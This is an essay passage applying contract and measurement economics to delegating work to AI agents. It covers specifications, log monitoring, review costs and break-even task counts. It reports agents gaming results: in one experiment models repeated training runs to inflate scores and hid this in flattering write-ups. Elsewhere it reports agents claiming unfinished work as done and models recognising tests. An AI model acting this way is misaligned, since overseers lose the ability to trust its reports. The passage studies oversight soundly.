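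Builders are familiar with the disputes in the model. When plans fail, the parties sign a change order, which amends the work and the price. The buyer may suspect bad workmanship, while the builder blames the incomplete plans. Bidders can also exploit gaps they notice before bidding. A builder who spots a flaw that will later bring him $1 million in extra profit can underbid competitors who missed it, so the buyer ends up hiring the contractor who kept quiet about the flaw.

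Bajari and colleagues examined private building projects in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. Buyers negotiated 44% of them with a chosen contractor and opened only 18% to all bidders. They were more likely to negotiate large projects and those involving many kinds of work, as the model predicts. The data did not record the form of contract, so the economists relied on usual industry practice, in which negotiated contracts are mostly cost-plus and auctioned ones almost always fixed-price. Buyers of complex buildings may also negotiate to get the builder's advice on the design, and the study could not separate this motive from the one in the model.

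Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) estimated in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* that adapting highway paving contracts cost between 7.5% and 14% of the winning bid. Contractors expect disputes and raise their prices to cover them.

### What an instruction to an agent leaves out

An instruction to an AI agent is an incomplete contract too. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield made this comparison in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Suppose someone tells a robot to carry boxes across a room, and a vase stands in the way. A human worker would walk around the vase without being told to, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock it over.

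Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the human worker's contract is just as incomplete, but that law and custom supply the missing terms. A court would find that the worker had a duty to take reasonable care, and most workers know this without legal advice. The researchers therefore suggest building AI systems that can draw on the same norms.

An office agent might be told to "pay the supplier invoices that are due this week". This instruction leaves out what to do if a supplier's bank details changed yesterday, if a manager is disputing one of the bills, or if paying them all would overdraw the account. The company that trained the model has filled some of these gaps by teaching it a good deal about normal business practice. The deployer fills others with its notes. The agent fills the rest when it acts, often without anyone else knowing there was a decision to make.

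As with Masten's components, the difficult case combines the two predictors. The instruction leaves something open, and only knowledge of the organization can settle it. An agent may well check changed bank details without being told to, but have no record that the owner has promised to pay one small supplier early.

An agent that notices such a gap can ask about it, as a human can. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) tested this on software repair tasks with important details removed, which a simulated user could supply if asked. Agents solved more of the tasks when they questioned the user, but they had difficulty telling incomplete descriptions from complete ones, and without encouragement to ask they often went ahead on their own assumptions. The models date from 2024 and are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the experiment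 is weak evidence of how often current agents guess. But it distinguishes making good use of an answer from recognizing that a question is necessary, and a deployer needs to test each ability separately.

A builder with a fixed-price contract has a financial reason to point out a gap in the plans. He will not do extra work unless the buyer signs a change order, so the buyer learns about the gap, though closing it may be expensive. An AI agent that earns nothing from a change order has no such reason to stop when its instructions don't cover a case. In the model, the parties always discover when the plans don't fit, and the loss comes from the negotiation that follows. With an agent, there may be no negotiation, and the deployer may discover the gap only when a customer complains.

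### Specifications as contracts for software

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* proposes closing more of the gaps in advance by having programmers write a specification before the agent writes any code. The specification should be tighter the more the code depends on a particular system and the less predictable the agent is. The paper describes four levels of control. At the lowest, a programmer reviews the code afterward. The second level is a description in ordinary language, and the third is an "executable contract", which consists largely of tests that a computer can run against the code. At the highest level, a project "constitution" sets rules for all later work, such as requiring human approval before a release.

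A small, self-contained feature in a new program, where a mistake would only look bad, needs no more than a review. A change that affects several parts of a program needs an executable contract before the agent starts. If such a change also handles payments or personal data, the rules for these belong in the constitution.

One argument for written specifications is that an agent given the same instructions twice may fill a gap differently, so the code can behave differently. A gap that caused no trouble in the first version may therefore cause trouble when the team generates the code again. A human programmer who has decided how to handle an empty form will probably remember the decision.

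The paper reports a trial with fourteen engineers in three teams at one software company. They used AI as before for two months, mostly with ordinary written requests, and then spent two months using Spec Kit, a GitHub tool that guides programmers from a specification to a plan and then to small tasks. Urgent late fixes fell from 3–5 to 1–2 per work cycle of two to four weeks, and withdrawn releases fell from 2–4 a month to at most one. The share of changed code reverted within two weeks fell from 12–18% to 6–10%. Writing the specification and plan took 45 to 90 minutes for a medium-sized feature.

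These figures are approximate, and the trial had no comparison group. The AI models may have improved during the four months, and the teams may have taken more care because they were trying a new method. The trial shows that experienced engineers can work this way at a tolerable cost, but not how much of the improvement came from the specifications.

The theoretical argument also has a weakness. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* treats a tighter specification as a form of hierarchy, citing Williamson's view that specific and uncertain work calls for hierarchical governance. But a detailed specification is closer to a detailed contract. In Williamson's theory, hierarchy is useful because nobody can write a complete contract and a manager can decide later what to do in the cases it leaves out. Bajari and Tadelis likewise find that buyers of complex projects accept less complete designs,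 whereas the paper proposes the most complete specifications for the most complex tasks.

The two positions can be reconciled if specifications take less work to write for software than for buildings. A team can use the same constitution for hundreds of tasks, and an agent can draft much of the rest. Spec Kit's developers report that it reduces the preparation of requirements, designs and test plans from about twelve hours to about fifteen minutes of human attention, although nobody outside the project has confirmed this. In the model, the buyer completes more of the design when designing takes less work. However, a specification that an agent drafts may depart from what the customer wants, and a person who spends fifteen minutes on it may not notice.

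### How much cheap rewriting solves

A deployer can rewrite an agent's instructions in a minute, and the agent starts again without a change order or a complaint. In the model, v(y) moves close to v because a change destroys little of the project's value. The deployer then has less reason to specify everything at the start. It can give a rough instruction, look at the result and correct it, as many programmers do.

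Revising the instruction after a first attempt works well if the task is self-contained and that attempt does no damage. A programmer who dislikes a draft can throw it away. But if the agent has already paid the wrong supplier, a better instruction does not bring the money back. Agents also work fast, so a correction that would have reached a human bookkeeper in time may arrive after the last payment has gone out.

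Building an agent to meet a revised specification is also less reliable than building it to meet the first version. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites results for a method called TDAD, in which one agent turns a specification into tests and a second keeps revising the instructions of the agent being built until that agent passes the tests. The process succeeded in 92% of trials with the first version of a specification and 58% with the revised one. On tests that the second agent had not seen, the average pass rate fell from 97% to 78%. There were only 24 trials, but they suggest that new requirements can be harder to satisfy when the old ones still apply.

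Most of the cost of coordinated adaptation may arise outside the deployer's conversation with the agent. On a snowy morning, an airline that ran its schedule through agents could reassign its landing slots in seconds, without asking an independent partner for consent. But someone would still have to decide which passengers should wait, and the crews, the airport and the passengers, who don't take instructions from the airline's agents, would have to adjust. If the flights belonged to an independent regional airline that used its own agent, the two companies would still disagree about who bears the cost, however quickly their agents exchanged messages.

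Because an agent's instructions are easy to rewrite, deployers can avoid much of the haggling that Bajari and Tadelis describe, at least where one deployer controls all the work. The deployer must still notice when the instructions no longer fit and decide what to do instead, and both tasks depend on people who know the organization.

Under the contractor mapping, people would keep the work whose requirements are likely to change. The subordinate mapping lets the deployer delegate that work under supervision, but only if the agent stops at gaps in its instructions that it cannot fill and someone is available to answer its questions. An organization could test whether agents stop by giving them tasks with a known detail missing and recording how often they ask about it before taking a step that is hard to undo.

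## Measurement difficulty: checking the result or watching the work

An instruction that covers every case is of little use if the deployer cannot tell whether the agent followed it. Human suppliers pose the same problem. A contract may explicitly require a cleaning firm to disinfect every desk each night, but the desks look the same in the morning whether or not the cleaners did so. The client could send swabs to a laboratory, which is outcome monitoring (judging work by its result), or install a camera, which is behavior monitoring (judging work by watching how it is done). The relative cost of the two affects whether firms hire employees or outside contractors.

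The economist Yoram Barzel described the basic problem in *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets* (1982). Few goods are uniform, and measuring each one's quality takes effort. If a grocer sells apples from an open bin at one price, customers pick through them for the best. Each customer gains, but the sorting does not improve the apples, so the time spent on it is a loss to the buyers and seller as a group. Sellers therefore try to reduce the need for measuring, for example with a guarantee or a brand name that customers trust.

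Common ownership can also reduce the amount of measurement needed. When a half-finished product passes from one firm to another, the firms have to measure it to agree on a price. A single owner of both stages can wait to measure the product until it is finished, when faults may be easier to see. However, the owner has to judge the employees who made it, and an employee on a fixed wage has less reason to take care than a supplier paid by results.

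### What happens to work that nobody measures

Paying employees by results can lead them to neglect work that isn't measured, a problem Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed in 1991. Suppose a company pays its bookkeeper $2 for each invoice she enters, and she can enter 20 an hour. She is also supposed to look for duplicate bills, but nobody measures that work. An hour spent on duplicates costs her $40 in bonuses. Raising the bonus to $3 increases that loss to $60, which gives her more reason to neglect the duplicates. Paying her for each duplicate she finds would not solve the problem, because a month without any may mean she looked carefully and there were none.

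Holmström and Milgrom showed that when two tasks compete for a worker's time and one is hard to measure, the employer may do best to weaken the rewards for both. If the employer cannot observe effort on one task at all, a flat salary may be best. The bookkeeper then enters invoices more slowly but has no financial reason to skip the rest of her job. Lafontaine and Slade note that this measurement problem can lead to vertical integration, since a firm can rely on a manager's overall judgment of an employee instead of rewarding each task separately.

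Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025) found an example of this distortion by combining data on drug companies' projects with data on their managers' pay. When a company based part of managers' pay on the progress of its projects, managers moved more projects into clinical trials, including less promising ones. A company can easily count the projects that enter trials, but it takes years to learn whether they should have. Contractors for public services may similarly cut quality that their contracts do not measure.

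An AI agent receives no bonus, but its developers may have trained it by rewarding results that a computer can score. The multi-task result suggests that such an agent may do well on the parts of a job that a computer can score and worse on the rest, even if it doesn't cheat on the checks.

### How two kinds of monitoring lead to opposite predictions

Economists once seemed to contradict each other about monitoring. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein wrote in 1984 that firms should be more likely to integrate when performance is difficult to monitor. James Brickley and Frederick Dark wrote in 1987 that firms should be more likely to franchise (leave an outlet to an independent owner) when monitoring is costly. Lafontaine and Slade quote both statements and reconcile them with a model in which a firm has two sources of information about a worker's effort.

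One source is sales. The other is direct observation, such as a visit to check how clean a restaurant is. Both are noisy, because sales depend partly on luck and a visit may fall on an unusual day. The worker receives a fixed wage plus a share of each measure. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the best weight on sales is:

α₁ = 1 / (1 + rσ₁₁ + σ₁₁/σ₂₂)

Here σ₁₁ is the variance of sales around what the worker's effort would produce, and σ₂₂ is the variance of direct observation. The term r measures how much the worker dislikes uncertain pay. A noisy measure makes pay depend on luck, and the firm has to compensate the worker for that risk. Swapping σ₁₁ and σ₂₂ gives α₂, the weight on direct observation. With r = 1, the weights are as follows:

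| Variance of sales | Variance of observation | Weight on sales | Weight on observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The more a worker's pay depends on sales, the more the worker resembles an independent business rather than an employee. Lafontaine and Slade therefore treat a low weight on sales in a worker's pay as vertical integration. If sales become a poor guide to effort, the weight falls from 0.33 to 0.11, and the firm does better with an employee it can watch. If the firm cannot easily watch the worker, the weight rises to 0.44, and an independent contractor is the better choice. Anderson and Schmittlein wrote about the difficulty of measuring results, and Brickley and Dark about the difficulty of observing behavior, so both pairs could be right.

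In this model, the worker's effort equals the sum of the two weights, and the ideal level is 1. Effort is 0.67 when both measures are good, 0.56 when one is poor, and only 0.33 when both are poor. One good measure therefore makes up for much of the other's weakness.

An AI agent has no wage and no dislike of uncertain pay, so α₁ cannot be its commission. But r drops out of the ratio of the two weights:

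α₁/α₂ = σ₂₂/σ₁₁

If observing an agent's work is four times as noisy as measuring its results, the results should get four times the weight. Statisticians use the same rule to combine two independent measurements of one quantity, and it applies to any deployer deciding how far to rely on an agent's results and how far on a record of its work. The rule assumes that both measures are right on average, which is a strong assumption if the agent reports its own results.

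### Sales forces, trucks and clinical trials

Anderson and Schmittlein studied makers of electronic components, which could employ their own salespeople or use independent sales representatives. Economists in this line of research asked managers how strongly they agreed, for example, that individual salespeople's results are very difficult to measure fairly or that team sales are common. Companies that found results harder to measure were more likely to employ their salespeople, as the model predicts. But the answers are managers' opinions, and managers who already employ a sales force may be more aware of how hard it is to evaluate.

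Researchers who study franchising generally use distance to measure the cost of monitoring behavior, since a company has to send someone to inspect a remote outlet. Lafontaine and Slade report that in every study with a statistically significant result, higher monitoring costs went with less company ownership.

Trucking is a better test because a new technology changed how easily companies could monitor drivers. Baker and Hubbard (2003), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, studied companies that could move goods in their own trucks or hire an outside carrier. A driver who only drives is easy to judge, because the carrier knows the distance and when the driver returned. Many drivers also unload and sort the cargo, and they may take longer over this and then drive too fast to make up the time, which the carrier can't detect from arrival times alone.

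From the late 1980s, trucking companies installed two types of on-board computers. Trip recorders let a company see afterward how drivers had divided their time. More advanced systems also reported the truck's location and let dispatchers message the driver. Baker and Hubbard expected trip recorders to favor a company's own trucks, because the recorders made it easier to supervise drivers with several duties. They expected location and messaging to favor outside carriers, which could use the information to find another customer's load for the return trip.

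They used American census surveys from 1987, 1992 and 1997, each covering more than 18,000 tractor-trailers, and grouped trucks by state, product, trailer and length of haul. Between 1992 and 1997, the share of hauls in companies' own trucks rose from 50% to 54% in groups that adopted many trip recorders. It fell from 57% to 55% in groups that adopted few computers, and from 42% to 39% in groups that adopted many advanced systems. In their main estimates, when trip recorder use grew by 20 percentage points more in one group than elsewhere, that group's share of hauls in companies' own trucks rose by about 2 points more. Replacing trip recorders with advanced systems in 20% of a group's trucks shifted 3 percentage points of its hauls to outside carriers.

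Baker and Hubbard compared changes within each group, which excluded the effect of permanent differences between kinds of haul. This comparison alone cannot rule out that some companies first decided to run their own trucks and then bought recorders for them. But a companion study, Baker and Hubbard's *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2000), supports the same conclusion. It found that on-board computers led to fewer drivers owning their trucks, especially on long hauls, and that employed drivers with computers drove better than those without them. Monitoring by computer had replaced ownership as a way to make drivers take care of the truck.

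Clinical trials also raise the multi-task problem. Drug companies can coordinate a trial themselves or pay a contract research organization to do it. Staff called monitors check that doctors' reports match patients' records, which is routine and easy to measure. They may also discover something about the trial that nobody asked them to look for. *Capturing Knowledge within and across Firm Boundaries* (Azoulay 2004) describes a trial of a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs that was enrolling patients very slowly. The monitors noticed that private clinics were enrolling patients more slowly than university hospitals, and traced this to a required lung biopsy, which the hospitals could analyze the same day but the clinics had to send away. The company replaced the biopsy with a type of X-ray, and enrollment improved.

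A contract can pay for accurate forms but can hardly specify a discovery of this kind. Azoulay therefore expected companies to outsource trials that mainly produced data and keep those that also produced new knowledge. He examined 6,826 trials at 53 companies from 1995 to 1999. His main measure of how much knowledge a trial was likely to produce was the share of university researchers in it. The results matched his prediction after he controlled for several other explanations. The measure is indirect, since companies may also send trials to universities because the disease is unusual or the patients are very ill. However, he reached similar conclusions using other features of the trials.

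He learned from interviews with the companies and their contractors that contractors would promise a team of veterans and then substitute beginners. Neither the buyer nor a court could tell whether the experienced staff had simply left. The main thing a drug company gave up by outsourcing was the right to choose who worked on a project. Someone who deploys a rented AI agent may be in a similar position if the supplier can change the model behind it.

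### Agent logs as a record of behavior

When results are hard to check, people keep the work under the contractor mapping, but an agent can do it under the subordinate mapping as long as someone can watch the agent work.

Agents seem well suited to monitoring. A trip recorder stored a few facts about a truck, but an agent's log can contain every command it ran, every file it opened and the text it wrote while deciding what to do. Producing the log takes almost no effort. The evidence from trucking suggests that such logs should favor supervised delegation.

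Reading an agent's logs can take a long time. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that their team spent over a hundred hours analyzing the logs from a study of just two research questions. This is reasonable for a scientific study, but few deployers could spend that long on the logs from ordinary work.

A survey of 203 software developers suggests that most don't monitor their agents' actions closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions, although 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Agents often ask permission before running a command or opening a file, but 64% of the developers often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. This was most common for connecting to the internet or outside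 tools (36%) and least common for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

Careful review of the finished code does not make up for approving an agent's actions without checking them closely, because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to examine the agents' requests less closely.

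The survey relies on self-reports from developers recruited through social media and a paid research platform. Approving a harmless request without close review can also be sensible. But the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did for six of the seven types of action, which is hard to explain by lower stakes.

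Even someone who reads the whole log may not learn why the agent acted as it did, because the list of commands shows only what happened. The agent's written reasoning can help, but it may be incomplete or wrong. Unlike a trip recorder's readings, which come from the truck, it comes from the agent being monitored. Models also increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so a clean log from a test is limited evidence of how an agent will behave in ordinary use.

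### Proofs, programs and research

Tasks vary greatly in how easily their results can be checked, which Tomašev and colleagues call verifiability. In their examples, a deployer can hand over mathematical proofs and formally verified code without trusting the agent, but open-ended research needs either a highly trusted agent or a lot of human oversight.

A formal proof is close to ideal for outcome monitoring. A program checks that each step follows from the ones before it, and the check is the same whether a famous mathematician or an unknown agent wrote the proof. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but this usually takes far less work than finding the proof. In the two-signal model, σ₁₁ is close to zero, so the deployer learns almost nothing more by watching the agent.

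Software is harder to check than proofs but easier than research. Anyone can find out in seconds whether a program starts. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) found that 31.7% of the agent-generated projects it examined needed manual debugging. This took a person about 15 minutes per failed project, or roughly eight hours per hundred projects generated. Agents have improved since then, but the study still shows that checking has two parts. A computer detected each failure with almost no effort, while a person had to work out its cause. Tests also cover only the behavior that someone thought to test, so a program can pass them all and still be insecure or hard to maintain.

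Research can be difficult to check even when it produces a number. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new method for training AI models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

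Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding improvements outside the task, the researchers put the figure at 15%. Sol's gain also seems to have come from existing methods.

The agents' own write-ups made the work look better. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs. Reporting the best of twenty runs will usually make even a useless method look like progress. Sol did not mention the repeated runs in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Both models described their new mechanisms in detail, though the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on.

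Much of this was visible in the logs. Both models had recognized that the extra runs would falsely inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Here behavior monitoring corrected a misleading outcome, as we would expect from the subordinate mapping. But Owen and Bye could not tell how much of the behavior was deliberate cheating, confusion, or incoherence. They also concluded that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which removes part of the benefit of delegating it.

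The two-signal model also fits agents least well here. Random noise sometimes makes a result look better than it is and sometimes worse, so a deployer can reduce it by averaging more results. The write-ups erred on the favorable side, so a deployer that averaged a hundred of them would still be too optimistic.

An agent can also report its work honestly and do it badly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 in credit for the model and additional computing time for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

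They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all of the engineering without help. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and drew conclusions the evidence did not support. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and logs and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. The agents had given up attractive claims when the data contradicted them.

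When the agents reviewed their own drafts, they raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, and they never recommended acceptance. However, they listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and responded mostly by adding caveats. It is also unclear how well these reviews work as a check, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

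Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. The sample is small because the quality of the papers was hard to measure. Each one needed days of work from an expert on that exact question. Ordinary peer review takes less time but is much noisier. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

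Newer models have not removed the problem. Hong (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI had tried six models on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### How long review takes and what it misses

Agents have made code much easier to produce, so the time people need to check it has become more important. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) cites a study of 806 open-source projects in which the amount of code added rose by 281% in the first month after a project adopted an agent, although the gain faded after two months. It also cites data from more than 10,000 developers showing that review time per proposed change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

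Reviewers also have to discuss agents' code more. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which analyzed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments about AI-generated code than about human-written code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce. About half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 41% often had agents report that work was finished when parts were missing or broken. Even so, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, so checking an agent's work can be demanding and still take less effort than doing it.

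*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people should stop reviewing code. Developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it, and the paper contends that AI reviewers now find so many defects that human review is no longer worth the time. That argument depends on how many defects the AI reviewers miss. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested this by planting errors in code and analysis and asking several models to find them. The combined reviews matched only 56.7% of the planted errors. The automatic matching may have overlooked some correct findings, and the models were older than the best ones of late 2026, but a deployer relying on such reviewers alone would have missed a large share of the errors.

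The same figure does not show that people would do better. None of these studies measures how many errors human reviewers miss in agents' work. Human approval of every change is also weak evidence of how closely anyone read it, a point *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes about companies that report large volumes of AI-written code approved by people.

The paper also explains why a conscientious reviewer might skim. Suppose a careful reading takes an hour of an engineer's time, worth $100, and prevents a serious defect once in fifty changes. If the defect would cost the company $3,000, the reading saves $60 on average, less than it costs. If the defect would cost $10,000, the reading saves $200 on average and is worth doing. A reviewer who has never seen a serious defect may assume the lower figure, and telling her to be more careful does not change the calculation. Adding more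 agents also does not give people more hours to review the agents' work. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the same issue in terms of span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise. They ask how many agents an expert can oversee before fatigue leads to too many errors.

Making the check easier may work better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites experiments in which people examined AI output more closely when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Similarly, in the survey of developers, those who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines a change adds or removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without a close look. These developers may just be more careful, but a diff also gives a reviewer something short and specific to read.

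## Frequency: when repetition repays the cost of setting up

Designing a good check on an agent's work takes the same effort whether the agent then pays ten invoices or ten thousand. Similarly, a firm that sets up its own legal department or negotiates a detailed supply contract pays for it at the start and recovers the money only through repeated use. More frequent transactions can therefore justify more governance.

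### Williamson's table

In 1979, Williamson classified transactions by how often the buyer makes them and how specific the supplier's investment is. He held uncertainty at a middling level to keep the scheme simple. Each cell below gives the arrangement he expected, with his example:

| | Not specific | Partly specific | Highly specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | Market (standard equipment) | Contract with a third party to settle disputes (customized equipment) | Contract with a third party to settle disputes (building a plant) |
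| Recurrent | Market (standard materials) | Long-term relationship between independent firms (customized materials) | Common ownership (a half-finished product that passes between stages at one site) |

When a transaction requires no specialized investment, the same arrangement suits frequent and occasional buyers, and frequency affects only how they find a good supplier. A frequent buyer can rely on its own experience, while an occasional buyer has to consult ratings or ask other customers.

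Frequency matters once the two sides depend on each other. A company that builds one plant in a decade cannot easily change builders halfway through, but a permanent organization to manage that one contract would cost more than it saved. The company and the builder therefore rely on an outsider when they disagree. Construction contracts often give this role to the architect.

Regular orders can justify the cost of setting up a closer relationship. Two independent firms can adjust terms as they go, and Williamson expected them to change quantities more easily than prices. A buyer that asks for fewer customized parts next month is probably telling the truth about its needs, because it has no other good source. A lower price takes money directly from the supplier, so the supplier may suspect a trick when the buyer asks for one. Firms can reduce this suspicion by tying the price to something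 both can verify, such as the price of copper. If the investment is so specific that the supplier serves only one buyer, the supplier has no advantage of scale, and the buyer may as well own the operation.

Governments build elaborate controls around single defense orders. Williamson explained this apparent counterexample by arguing that such contracts are so large and last so long that they amount to repeated dealings. He also thought governments would make more of these goods themselves if they were better at production.

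### Why frequency predicts less than the other features

Tadelis and Williamson leave frequency out of their main analysis because of its "ambiguous implications." Repetition strengthens the case for an in-house department, but also for an outside supplier with a reputation to protect.

Suppose a supplier earns $100 on each order and could save $500 once by using poor materials, but would then lose the customer. The lost earnings would cancel out the saving after five orders. That takes two and a half years at two orders a year, so the supplier may be tempted, but only three months at twenty orders a year. More frequent orders therefore give the supplier more reason to behave well, but they also lower the cost per order of an in-house department, and frequency alone is not enough to tell which effect is larger.

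An AI agent that keeps no memory and earns no profit has no future orders to protect, so repeated use gives it no reason to guard its reputation. The company that supplies the agent does have future orders to protect, but its reputation depends on how the model performs for all its customers, so one deployer's repeated use has little effect. Frequent tasks are therefore better candidates for delegation mainly because repetition repays the cost of setting up, whether the agent resembles a contractor or a subordinate.

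### The break-even number of tasks

Before an agent can do a task reliably, someone has to write its instructions, build tests and decide which systems it may use. Let F be the cost of this preparation. Let h be the cost of having a person do the task once, a the cost of running the agent once, and c the average cost of checking and correcting its work. The deployer recovers its preparation cost after N tasks:

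N = F / (h − a − c)

Take the job of comparing a supplier's monthly statement with the company's own records. A bookkeeper spends $20 worth of time on each statement. The agent costs $1 to run, and checking and correcting its work costs $9, so the company saves $10 per statement. If preparation costs $6,000, the company breaks even after 600 statements. At 20 statements a year, that takes 30 years. At 20,000 a year, it takes 11 days. (The calculation leaves out rare, very expensive mistakes, which a full comparison of costs has to include.)

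Instructions also need upkeep, because suppliers replace models and the company changes its rules. If upkeep costs $1,000 a year, the company needs 100 statements a year to cover it. At 20 statements a year, it saves only $200, so it has a net loss of $800 every year and never recovers the setup cost.

Rare tasks can still be worth handing to an agent. The company could spend $50 on a short instruction and have the bookkeeper check each result more thoroughly. If the extra checking reduces the saving to $5 per statement, the company breaks even after ten statements, or six months at the lower volume. The more expensive preparation is better only after 1,190 statements. As in Williamson's table, low frequency rules out specialized governance more often than it rules out the transaction itself.

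A supplier can also combine many customers' rare tasks. If a thousand companies each compare 20 statements a year, a supplier can prepare and test an agent once for all 20,000. Williamson noted that ordinary suppliers also gain from pooling demand this way. Pooling works only if the task is nearly the same for every customer, so it helps least with rare tasks that depend on one organization's rules. For a one-time job such as moving the accounts to new software, a company might instead pay an outside accountant to examine the result, much as a builder's client relies on the architect.

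### What a record of past work can establish

Repetition also produces a record, which can justify less checking. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of tasks has a 0.99ⁿ chance of completing n tasks without one, which falls just below 5% at n = 299. A deployer that has seen 299 tasks without a mistake can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. More generally, n tasks without a mistake rule out error rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level.

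| Error rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at 20 tasks a year | Time at 20,000 tasks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 17 months | Half a day |
| 1% | 299 | 15 years | 5 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 years | 8 weeks |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,500 years | 18 months |

A single mistake raises the number of runs needed for the 1% bound from 299 to 473. A deployer will never run a rare task often enough to establish a low error rate from its own experience, so it has to rely on tests or other users' results. Like Williamson's occasional buyer, it learns from others only to the extent that their tasks resemble its own.

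The calculation assumes that the checker finds every mistake. If she finds only half of them, 299 apparently clean runs rule out error rates of 2% or more, instead of 1% or more. It also assumes that the agent and the mix of tasks stay the same. A new model may be better, but the old model's record can't prove that.

A low average error rate is also weak evidence about unusual cases. If one statement in fifty is in a foreign currency, 300 runs will include about six. Getting all six right is compatible with an error rate of up to 39% on foreign-currency statements.

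### The same mistake in every copy

If a company runs ten copies of one agent with the same instructions, all ten are likely to misunderstand the same thing, whereas ten bookkeepers misunderstand different things.

Suppose a tax rule applies to 400 of the company's 20,000 statements each year, and any bookkeeper has a 5% chance of misreading it. If ten bookkeepers share the work equally, each handles 40 of these statements. On average, the team gets 20 wrong a year, and it is extremely unlikely that all ten misread the rule. An agent with the same 5% chance also gets 20 wrong on average, but it has a 95% chance of getting none wrong and a 5% chance of getting all 400 wrong.

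The bookkeepers may also discover the problem when two of them treat similar statements differently. Copies of an agent agree with each other, so comparing their answers reveals little about an error they share. Running more copies lengthens the record but doesn't necessarily add independent evidence.

In one respect, though, a repeated mistake is easier to deal with. If the agent misreads the rule every time, a reviewer can find the problem by looking at one affected statement, and one change to the instructions corrects every copy. The danger is greatest when the affected cases are too rare to appear in the record. A rule that applies to one statement in a thousand has a 74% chance of never coming up in 300 runs. The damage then depends on how many tasks the agents complete before someone reviews a case where the rule applies.

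### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is using this kind of accumulated record to decide how closely physicians must supervise an AI system. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health announced a state-authorized pilot in which its app issues first prescriptions for acne. ABC News reported in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) that patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The system can choose only among approved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

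For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews every case afterward. In the third stage, physicians review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology describes a weekly sample, but ABC News, relying on the company's description, reports that physicians review 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

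The early reviews are part of the preparation cost. ABC News reports that two physicians independently examine each of the first 100 prescriptions, which is probably more work than having one physician write them. The company can recover that expense only if it then serves many more patients with lighter review.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. One hundred patients without a serious event rule out a rate above about 3%, and 500 rule out a rate above 0.6%. That is enough to detect a system that often harms people, but showing that serious harm is as rare as one in 10,000 would take some 30,000 patients. The case for starting with acne creams therefore depends mostly on what physicians already know about the drugs. The first two stages may also last only four and eight weeks, too short to reveal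 slow side effects.

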